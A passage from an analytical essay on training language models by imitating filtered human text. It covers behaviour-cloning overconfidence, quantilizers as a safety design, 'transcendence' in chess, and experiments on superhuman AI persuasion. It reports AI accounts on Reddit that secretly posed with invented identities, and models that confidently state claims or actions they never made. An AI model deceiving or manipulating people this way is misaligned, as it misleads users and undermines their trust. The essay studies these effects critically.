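### Copying confidence without knowledge

Even training on an expert's answers could produce an overconfident model. Suppose an expert baker answers every question without hedging and is right 90% of the time. A model can learn her confident tone quickly because it appears in every answer. Her knowledge is much harder to learn, because a given fact about rye flour may appear in only one. If the trained model knows 60% of the answers and guesses wrongly on the rest, it will be confidently wrong on 40% of questions, four times as often as the baker. It will sound just as sure as she does to a reader. Even if a quarter of its guesses are right, it will still be confidently wrong on 30%.

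Training a model to imitate confident experts encourages it to sound certain even when it is guessing. Suppose a baker always names one explanation for a flat loaf without hedging, and the model can't tell which of four explanations is correct. Training maximizes the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to the baker's answers. If the model gives each explanation a probability of 1/4, each answer adds ln(1/4), or −1.39, to that sum. If it reserves half of its probability for "I'm not sure", each explanation gets 1/8 and each answer adds −2.08, which is worse. Training therefore pushes the probability of "I'm not sure" toward zero. When someone later asks about a flat loaf, the model picks one of the four explanations at random and states it as confidently as the baker would.

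Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes the general problem. A model that lacks some of the demonstrator's information behaves as though it had guessed the missing part and then treated the guess as something it had observed. This follows from the rule for averaging over an unknown *h*:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing an answer *x* from the left side is equivalent to picking a value of *h* at random and then answering as someone who knew it to be true would. Gao worries mainly that nothing in the output shows where the model guessed. The same problem can arise when the model lacks a skill rather than a fact. If the demonstrator is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a model that is bad at arithmetic will rarely use one either.

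*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how one such guess affects what comes after it. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the correct box, but the recordings don't include what the expert knew. When the model chooses for itself, it picks each box half the time, which is reasonable. But it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, just as it would treat the expert's, and predicts a prize with certainty when the true chance is 1/2.

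Writing "your yeast is dead" in a forum answer is the equivalent of opening a box. In the training data, people usually wrote those words because they had evidence that the yeast was dead, so after writing them, the model continues as though it had such evidence too. It may go on to explain how the yeast died and how to store the next packet. Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the model treats its own words as actions, not as evidence about the world, and learns only from what happens next. They show that it also disappears if the model can see everything relevant that the expert saw.

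Filtering can add to the problem by removing examples of doubt. The selection formula gives a rough idea of how many it removes, using only a feature's correlation with the score, whatever its cause. If the correlation of 0.68 that Hosking and colleagues found between assertiveness and quality held across a large collection, keeping the top 1% by rating would raise assertiveness by 1.8 standard deviations. On Reddit, where tentative words only slightly lowered the odds of a high score, the same cutoff would make posts less tentative by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. There is therefore much more reason to worry about losing hedged answers with paid ratings than with votes, at least going by Reddit's opening posts.

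Keeping the hedged answers would only partly fix the problem. A baker writes "I'm not certain, but" when she is unsure, so a model that copies her faithfully will hedge on the same questions. It will still sound certain about questions that are easy for her but hard for it. A filter that succeeds in finding more knowledgeable demonstrators can even make this mismatch worse, because the model then copies confidence that they have earned by knowing more than the average user.

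### An experiment in copying ChatGPT

In 2023, many developers were training small, freely available models on answers from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, and some claimed that the copies were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, along with ChatGPT's answers from a research collection and public chat servers. They trained several models on this data, including versions of LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

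About 70 paid raters compared the copy's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the copy's answers as equal or better. Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
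|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

The training changed LLaMA's tone much faster than its knowledge. GPT-4, which Gudibande and colleagues used as a judge, rated 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before the training and 99% after the smallest amount they reported, 20 million word fragments. The figure was 98% with larger amounts, up to 150 million, and also 98% for ChatGPT itself. The copies also learned to use lists where ChatGPT did and to write answers of similar length. When asked to compare two machine learning methods, the best copy wrote a neat overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely inaccurate.

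The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models lost knowledge. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference, and Gudibande and colleagues think some of the decline occurred because the chatty training data didn't suit the format of the tests. The safer conclusion is that training on general conversations made the copies much more polished but added no measurable knowledge. The copies also imitated an AI system rather than a crowd of people, and the researchers did not filter by votes, so the experiment is evidence about copying style, not about selecting for it.

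The bottom row of the table weakens the critics' case. When the training questions closely resembled the test questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT narrowed by 7 points. Imitation can therefore teach competence if the examples cover the task well. A model trained on a forum's best answers might learn a lot about common baking problems but learn only to sound confident about rare ones.

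### What changes with more capable models?

Supporters of filtered imitation can reply that the overconfidence comes from a lack of knowledge, which better models reduce. If the baker's copy knew 80% of the answers instead of 60%, its rate of confident errors would fall from 40% to 20%, and at 90% it would match hers. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model improved accuracy much more than adding more conversations to copy. Since the tone had almost no room to improve, a stronger model should mostly improve competence.

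Their models were small and date from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate a copy would be today. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that overconfidence wasn't limited to cheap copies of ChatGPT, but their tests didn't isolate the effect of imitation.

Gao expects the miscalibration to persist even in superhuman models, because nothing in the objective rewards a model for matching its confidence to its own knowledge. A model that knows more than its demonstrator has the opposite problem of appearing to know less than it does. If it knows 95% of the answers and copies a baker who gets 90% right, it must reproduce her mistakes to imitate her exactly. It may also ask questions it can already answer, because she would have needed to ask them. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model.

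Greater capability also can't give a model information it never received. A forum user may write "I rang the manufacturer, and they said the seal is faulty", and other readers may rightly upvote the answer because the user made the call. A model that copies such answers will report phone calls it never made, even if it knows a lot about seals. Putting more of the situation into the prompt helps, as Ortega and colleagues' result implies, but Gao points out that many interactions depend on more unstated information than a developer can supply.

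Selecting answers by approval can still favor appeal over competence even if the model copies those answers perfectly. In the example with weights of 0.3 for competence and 0.6 for appeal, the top 1% of answers are 0.80 standard deviations above average in competence and 1.60 in appeal. A weak model that learned all of the appeal but only half of the competence would gain four times as much appeal as competence. A stronger model that learned all of both would still gain twice as much. Lowering that ratio further would require a different score or voters better able to tell which answers are right.

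## Can a model that copies people become more persuasive than they are?

Filtering only selects from texts that already exist. People wrote every answer in the forum's top 1%, so a model that copied those answers exactly could produce only what people already produce, and could produce any given kind of answer only so much more often than they do. A model that copies people can still outdo them in several ways, some mainly helping it to be right and others mainly helping it to persuade.

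### The limit on an exact copy

Suppose a randomly chosen answer on the forum is *x* with probability $D(x)$, and the developer keeps the top fraction *q* of answers. An answer that passes the filter makes up a share $D(x)/q$ of what remains, and one that fails makes up none of it. A model that imitates the remaining answers exactly therefore gives *x* with a probability $Q_q(x)$ that obeys

$$Q_q(x) \le \frac{D(x)}{q}$$

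If the filter keeps only the top 1% of texts, no text becomes more than 100 times as frequent as before. If one forum answer in a million is exceptionally skillful manipulation, the model will write such an answer at most once in 10,000 answers.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this limit in a design for safer AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", a system that ranks possible actions by a score and picks at random from the top few percent instead of taking the best one. The highest-scoring action may be a bizarre one that exploits a flaw in the score. If the actions come from what people would do, a random pick from the top 1% is much less likely to be bizarre.

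Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a version of quantilization that is the same as filtered imitation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* adds that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, such as one prompted to produce good answers.

The limit on frequency also limits harm. Suppose the average forum answer does a penny's worth of harm that the votes don't register. Even if the filter kept all the harmful answers, the top 1% would do at most £1 of harm each on average. Taylor proved in general that the expected harm from relying on the top 1% is at most 100 times that from relying on the unfiltered distribution.

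Her guarantee is weaker if some answers also do good that the votes don't reflect, because that good can offset harm in the average. Suppose this hidden good can be worth up to 10 pence per answer, and the average answer does a penny of net harm. Carey's extension of the theorem then allows up to £10.90 of harm per answer in the top 1%, since the other 99% could each be doing 10 pence of good. If the hidden good has no limit, only imitating all the demonstrations without a filter still has a guarantee.

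Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. Systems trained to maximize the score did badly at the real goal in all three, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation, which doesn't filter by score, in only one task, where a hopping robot had to move forward but was scored on leaning forward. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

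The limit also applies to one text at a time. In a conversation of ten replies, each reply can be 100 times as frequent as usual, so the whole conversation can be $100^{10}$ times as frequent. Suppose 1% of forum replies are manipulative and those replies get the most votes. Ten manipulative replies in a row would almost never occur among unfiltered replies, but the filtered model would produce them every time. MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The limit also assumes a single round of filtering, and each further round on the model's own answers could multiply it again.

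### Steady quality

An exact copy of everyone's answers can't beat the best person on average. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved this for *k* demonstrators who all answer the same mix of questions equally often. The imitator's answers are a mixture of theirs, so its average result *R* is the average of their results:

$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{person } i) \le \max_i R(\text{person } i)$$

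*R* can stand for the share of answers that are right, or equally for the share of readers who change their minds.

A filter gets around this by removing the worse part of each person's work. If three bakers are each right 70% of the time and a filter keeps only their correct answers, a model that copies what is left will always be right, although none of the bakers is. If the filter instead keeps only charming answers, the model will be charming every day, even if each baker is charming only one day in ten.

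Steady quality therefore adds more to whichever trait the score tracks more closely. In the earlier example, where votes weighted competence at 0.3 and appeal at 0.6, the model would be consistently a little more competent and much more appealing. It would be consistently more persuasive only if appealing text also changes minds.

### Averaging away mistakes

A developer can also change how often the model chooses something other than its most likely option, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each option with the probability it learned in training. Near 0, it almost always chooses the most likely one. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move and the rest are split evenly among six blunders. A model that imitates these players exactly finds the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near 0, the same model finds it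 almost every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 10%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with real chess games. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move, using a collection of about a billion games from the website Lichess. Each model's training data included only games by players below a certain rating, and no model received the rules or a view of the board. They then measured each model's rating over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

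| Highest-rated players in the training data | Model's rating at a temperature near 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its players |

The first two models clearly outplayed everyone they had copied, but only at low temperatures. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions in which a mistake would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The lower temperature also raised the share of positions in which the model chose the best move from 22.6% to 29.6%.

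Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to improve because better players make more similar moves, which leaves less disagreement to average away. The moves of players below 1500 did vary less in the positions common enough to compare. Strict filtering could cause the same problem, because it also tends to make the demonstrations more alike. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that averaging removes errors, and they offer no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

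A low temperature also breaks the 1/*q* limit. If the most common of the kept answers made up one in 5,000 of the answers people originally gave to a question, a model that always writes its most likely answer will give it 5,000 times as often as people did. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore doesn't cover such a model.

### Mistakes that people share

Averaging works like a vote. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time.

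*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied these conditions with made-up facts about fictional people and places, which the model could not already have known. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts and believed random falsehoods in place of the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each knew 20% of the facts, got more than 80% right at a temperature of 0. About 20 experts gave the true answer to each question, and the other 80 gave many different false ones, so the true answer was usually the most common. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

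Abreu and colleagues point out that people's errors are rarely so independent, because people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions. A popularity filter can make this worse. Suppose 60% of forum answers about old church windows correctly say that glass doesn't flow, and 40% repeat the myth that it does. A low-temperature model trained on all these answers always gives the correct one. Now suppose the myth makes a better story, so answers that repeat it are three times as likely to pass the filter. Two-thirds of the kept answers then repeat the myth, so a low-temperature model trained on them always repeats it.

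In this example, the harm comes from the filter and the averaging combined. An independent slip, such as writing 40 degrees instead of 50, gets no extra votes, so averaging soon removes it. But if the audience enjoys a mistake, the filter makes it more common, and low temperature then makes it universal. The same happens with style. If most of the kept answers open confidently, the model may do so every time, even though a third of its demonstrators hedged.

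Averaging could make a model more persuasive by removing each writer's own faults, such as an insult or a long digression. It could also remove an unusual argument that would have changed someone's mind. The experiments with chess games and fictional facts tested neither effect. The evidence shows that averaging improves competence when errors are independent, and the arithmetic shows how it can spread popular errors.

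### Combining several people's skills

A model can also outdo each of its demonstrators by answering river questions like the hydrologist and beetle questions like the entomologist. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, and it can work even if most people share the same misconceptions. Its condition is that people write more about what they know than about what they don't. For two people *a* and *b*, write $r_a(x)$ for how well *a* answers question *x*, and $g_a(x)$ for the share of the answers to *x* that *a* supplies. For a model to beat both people, this average over the questions must be positive:

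$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

In a simulation where each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy once there were enough experts and they mostly stuck to their own subjects.

Forums probably satisfy this condition fairly well, since bakers tend to answer questions about bread. Filtering answers by votes changes whose answers fill the training data. The filter strengthens the condition if experts' answers pass more often on their own subjects. But if an entertaining generalist gets more votes than the hydrologist on river questions, the model learns about rivers from the generalist, which weakens the condition.

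A harder case is a question that nobody in the training data could answer, though two people each knew half of what was needed. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that combined facts from two experts' separate subjects. The model answered 34% correctly, while a simple guess based on the type of answer would have scored 20%. Wording the training facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%, and letting the model first write out the fact that connected the two subjects raised it to over 60%. Imitation can therefore produce some knowledge that none of the demonstrators had, though here the model only had to combine two facts.

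A model may also combine people's persuasive skills, such as one writer's use of statistics with another's clear arguments. Abreu and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results support superhuman competence more than superhuman persuasion. But a model that has learned facts from thousands of specialists can provide more information on any subject than one human debater, and that matters a great deal for persuasion.

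### Asking for a score that nobody has earned

With labeled training, a user can ask for an answer with a million votes even if the best answer on the forum received 3,000. The model has to extrapolate such an answer from the relationship it learned between text and votes.

*Decision Transformer* (2021) describes models trained on recordings of play, each labeled with the score that followed. In Pong and two simulated movement tasks, the models almost exactly achieved the different scores researchers requested. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the researchers could also request more than the best recorded score, which they took as evidence that the method can sometimes extrapolate.

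But nothing in the training guarantees this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the training objective doesn't constrain what a model does when someone requests a score far above any in the data. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a related weakness in models that write dialogue, which need high-scoring replies in their data whether a developer uses score labels or trains only on the top-scoring replies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model of this kind may struggle to combine useful parts of two mediocre demonstrations if nobody in the data has combined them.

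Asking a model for a high vote count also favors risky answers. Suppose a careful explanation always gets 100 votes, while a joke gets 2,000 votes one time in 100 and none otherwise. The explanation earns five times as many votes on average, but every answer labeled 2,000 is a joke. A model asked for 2,000 votes will therefore tell jokes, and 99 in 100 of them will fail. Training only on answers with more than 100 votes would have the same effect, since only the successful jokes would remain.

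*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between what counts as success and what the developer wants. When the two match, imitating successes is a cautious way to improve on the demonstrations, and its main fault is that it may improve on them too little. On a forum, they match only partly. An answer's appeal may keep increasing after it is fully accurate, so asking the model for extreme scores favors appeal, if it has any effect.

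### Speed and volume

A model that imitates people's writing can produce similar text much faster than they did. Someone may spend an hour consulting several sources and writing a long forum answer. A model that has learned to write such answers can produce one in seconds during a conversation, while a human opponent would still be typing the first sentence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) provides the best evidence of how much this matters. The researchers later revised the paper to add a follow-up survey. In four preregistered experiments, with the main analyses fixed before data collection, they recorded 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Each person talked to an AI model or to one of 295 human persuaders, without being told which. A control group discussed a neutral subject with an AI.

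The first three experiments covered ten UK policy proposals. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and received the issues a week in advance.

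| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points of attitude change |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by the tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The AI models outperformed people who were trying hard, including experts who could earn cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The models also beat every individual persuader, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates of how much individuals within each group differed. They therefore meet the strict definition of "superhuman" persuasion in text conversations with strangers.

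In the second experiment, some debaters received a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, review their results and see what it would have written at important moments. The debaters trailed the AI models by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. The researchers also tested a version of the AI whose responses were limited to roughly the length and speed of a human debater's.

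| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

When limited to human length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, who were very good persuaders. The unrestricted version was more persuasive because it wrote five times as many words and replied almost instantly.

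Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words mattered because they contained more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Once the analysis adjusted for that number, the AI had no clear advantage over people. But the link between claims and persuasion is a correlation between groups, and the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed. It also doesn't show why more claims persuade. Their effects may add up, one of them may be the argument the listener needed, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

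The conditions made slow typing more of a handicap than it usually is. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might have done better. People might also do better speaking than typing, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video added little to political messages.

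Confident language explained less of the AI's advantage than critics of filtered imitation might expect. Earlier research had linked one model's advantage to words that express conviction. In these experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for both left its advantage just as large. Human persuaders reported using stories, shared values or careful listening more than facts in 71% of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

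Making more claims helps persuasion much more than it helps accuracy. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of mind. Listeners could barely tell when their partner was misleading them. The correlation between the share of false claims and listeners' suspicion that the partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

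In the fourth experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The effect therefore extends beyond survey answers to donations, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

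Most of the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. For donations, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Whether an advantage of this size is dangerous depends partly on how many conversations a model holds.

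### How much does selecting good persuaders add?

The tournament gives a rough idea of what a developer might gain by choosing demonstrators for how well they persuade. Randomly chosen laypeople moved attitudes 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, and the tournament's winners moved them 7.2 points more. Selection therefore added at most about 2.5 points, because differences in pay and the winners' practice in the tournament may explain part of the gap.

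The small differences between individuals suggest a similar figure. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the true persuasive effects of people in the same group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If those effects follow a bell curve, the top 1% of a group would average 2.665 standard deviations, or about 1.9 points, above the group's mean. Among the elite debaters, the estimated spread was zero, and the researchers used 0.7 as a cautious substitute. Even at 0.7, a perfect copy of the top 1% of debaters would close less than half of the AI's 4.6-point lead.

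Selecting by votes would probably add even less, since votes measure approval rather than persuasion, which the tournament measured. Single texts could vary in persuasiveness more than people do, in which case filtering texts could help more than filtering people. But a developer would need a great many readers to identify the most persuasive texts, because one reader's change of mind is weak evidence of how persuasive a text is. On these figures, letting an imitator write quickly and at length would make it more persuasive than filtering its demonstrators would.

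None of this shows that filtered imitation alone would produce such a persuader. The experiments used models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developers train them with reinforcement learning and other methods as well as imitation. The researchers also told the models to provide a lot of information, the strategy that earlier work had found most effective. A model trained only by filtered imitation would be just as fast, but it might run out of relevant facts, lose track of the conversation or copy the short messages of human chats. The tie at human length and speed makes it plausible that human-level writing at machine speed is enough, but none of these experiments tested such a model.

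### Would persuasion come before competence?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in an October 2023 post that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support his prediction of superhuman persuasion, at least for text. His claim that it would arrive well before superhuman general intelligence is harder to judge because there is no agreed test of general intelligence.

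In individual fields where a machine can check the result, competence has sometimes come before persuasion. Zhang and colleagues recall that IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, long before any program could hold a persuasive conversation. AlphaZero later became far stronger through reinforcement learning, playing against itself and learning from which side won. The models that only imitated players rated up to 1000 or 1300 stopped at about 1500, slightly below the easiest version of Stockfish in the tests. Imitation was enough to beat the players they copied, but the programs that surpassed all human players did more than imitate. Deep Blue relied mainly on searching huge numbers of possible moves, and AlphaZero combined search with what it learned from its own games.

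In mathematics and programming, as in chess, a machine can check the results. A proof checker or a set of software tests can grade millions of attempts, and a developer can train a model on the results. This gives developers a way to raise competence in these fields far above the human level without relying on anybody's approval. Grading persuasion is slow and expensive because somebody has to talk to the model and report whether their opinion has changed.

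Evolution also gives a reason to expect superhuman competence before superhuman persuasion. The ability to persuade others has long affected who survived and had children, while the ability to prove theorems has not, so humans may be closer to the best possible at persuasion than at mathematics. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest one reason this argument may fail. The AI didn't need better arguments than the debaters had because it could deliver far more of them, writing 294 words in under a second, which humans did not evolve to do.

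Which ability comes first therefore depends on how the developer filters the training examples. Filtered imitation gives a model the speed to write long messages full of factual claims, which makes it persuasive, but training checks whether those claims are right only if the developer uses an automatic test of correctness as the filter. If the filter is upvotes, superhuman persuasion is more likely to come before superhuman competence, as Altman predicted.

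## What happened when models were trained on approved or persuasive text?

To test filtered imitation directly, researchers would train one model on a forum's most approved answers and another on ordinary ones, then measure how well each persuades and how often each is right. The closest experiments do only part of this. Some researchers trained models on text that had changed people's minds, others used text that had received likes, and most measured only persuasion or only competence.

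### Comments that had changed minds

Users of r/ChangeMyView have for years awarded deltas to replies that persuaded them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI-written replies on the forum without telling its users. Some of these replies came from a model trained on the replies that had earned deltas. The team reported its results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

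The researchers' software randomly assigned each new post to one of three groups. In the generic group, AI models saw only the post before writing a reply. In the personalized group, they also received another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In the last group, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply. The researchers had made this version by supervised fine-tuning, which means they trained the existing model further to reproduce a chosen set of texts, in this case earlier comments that had won deltas. The model thus imitated human persuaders selected by deltas instead of votes.

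The table shows how often each kind of reply won a delta. The last two columns show where a human user with that rate would rank among regular users and among experts. Regular users had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Source of the reply | Won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
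|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized models | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic models | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

The fine-tuned model won deltas about three times as often as the forum's commenters, but only about half as often as models without that training. About a quarter of the expert users had a higher success rate than the fine-tuned model, so it did not meet the strong bar for superhuman persuasion. If copying successful persuaders were the main route to superhuman persuasion, the fine-tuned model should have done best.

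The comparison is imperfect because the groups used different models. The generic and personalized replies came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned replies came only from GPT-4o. Claude or Llama may have been better at this task than GPT-4o. A fair test would have compared fine-tuned GPT-4o with ordinary GPT-4o.

The researchers also used best-of-16 selection in every group. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, and another language model chose one through a knockout tournament. The 9% therefore measures imitation and selection together, and imitation alone might have scored lower. Selection may also have helped the other groups more. It can improve results more when the drafts vary, and 16 drafts from three different models probably vary more than 16 from one model trained on a single kind of comment.

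Chance could also account for some of the gap. The team replied to 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If the three groups were of equal size, a simple test of 9.0% against 16.8% gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the difference is only just significant. The deletions might also have inflated the success rates of all the AI replies, if people who kept their original opinion were more likely to delete their posts.

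If the fine-tuned model really was worse, the most likely reason is that it had learned to write like a forum user. In the 2026 experiments against debaters and canvassers, the AI lost most of its advantage when researchers limited it to human length and speed. A model that copies human comments would tend to copy their length, so it might make fewer claims. This is a guess because the abstract doesn't report how long the replies were.

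The comparison with human commenters has its own problems. The AI accounts usually replied about 15 minutes after a post appeared, and early replies on this forum have better odds of persuading the poster. The researchers say their results held after they adjusted for the delay, but they don't mention adjusting for invented life stories. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as, among others, a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counselor and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement. Honest commenters can't invent a biography to suit their argument, so some of the AI's lead may come from lying.

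The AI accounts also earned approval, collecting more than 10,000 karma from their comments, or roughly nine points for each post they answered. So AI replies as a whole both persuaded post authors and pleased onlookers. The abstract doesn't break down karma by group or report whether the replies that won deltas also got the most votes, which would have helped test how closely approval and persuasion go together.

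This team is unlikely to run that test. When the researchers disclosed the experiment in April 2025, critics objected that the forum's users had not given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had warned the principal investigator. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported that the researchers had told the AI models that the users had consented.

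404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that Reddit banned the accounts and began legal action, and that the researchers decided not to publish. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment beforehand but had no power to enforce them. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* added that the committee planned stricter reviews. Without a full paper, outsiders can't check how many comments the team used for fine-tuning or how the groups' replies differed, so the result is a useful hint from a real forum but weak evidence for a general claim about imitation.

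### The most persuasive AI conversations

Some of the researchers behind the 2026 experiments had already compared imitation with selection on a much larger scale, and with participants' consent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. *Science* published the work in December 2025, according to a press release by Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*.

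The researchers used conversations from their first experiment to train models for the second. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, to reproduce 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers tested each method alone, both together and neither, using the same base models in every group.

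They also used one AI model to extract the checkable claims from each conversation and another to search the web and score their accuracy. Professional fact-checkers scored a sample, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the AI's. The table gives the average effect of each method across the two Llama models.

| Method | Change in persuasion, in points | Change in the share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
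|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive text made the models more accurate but not detectably more persuasive, the reverse of what critics of filtered imitation would have predicted. The p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.7 points for the change in persuasion, so a large gain is unlikely here. The reward model's effects were closer to what the critics fear, although the loss of accuracy was small.

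But the models in this experiment copied AI systems such as GPT-4o, not people. Those systems were already fluent, quick and full of factual claims. The fine-tuned models had little new to learn about style, and they may have become more accurate because the systems they copied were more accurate. They might have learned something different from an expert human persuader, for better or worse. The experiment is much better evidence about whether persuasion works as a filter than about what models would learn from people's writing.

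Persuasion makes a poor filter for single conversations because most of the difference between them comes from the listener. Suppose, as an invented example, that changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, but differences in how well the AI argued contribute a standard deviation of only 2. The rest depends on who was listening. How well the AI argued then has a correlation of only 0.1 with how far the person moved. A developer who keeps the top 10% of conversations gets these average gains, using the selection intensity of 1.755 from the earlier example:

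$$\text{listener's movement: } 1.755 \times 20 \approx 35 \text{ points} \qquad \text{quality of argument: } 1.755 \times 0.1 \times 2 \approx 0.35 \text{ points}$$

In the conversations the developer kept, listeners moved 35 points more than average, mostly because they were easily persuaded. The AI's arguments were only about 0.35 points better than average, so a model that copied them perfectly would gain only that much, which is well within the interval for the fine-tuned models. Deltas would have the same problem, since some people award them more readily than others.

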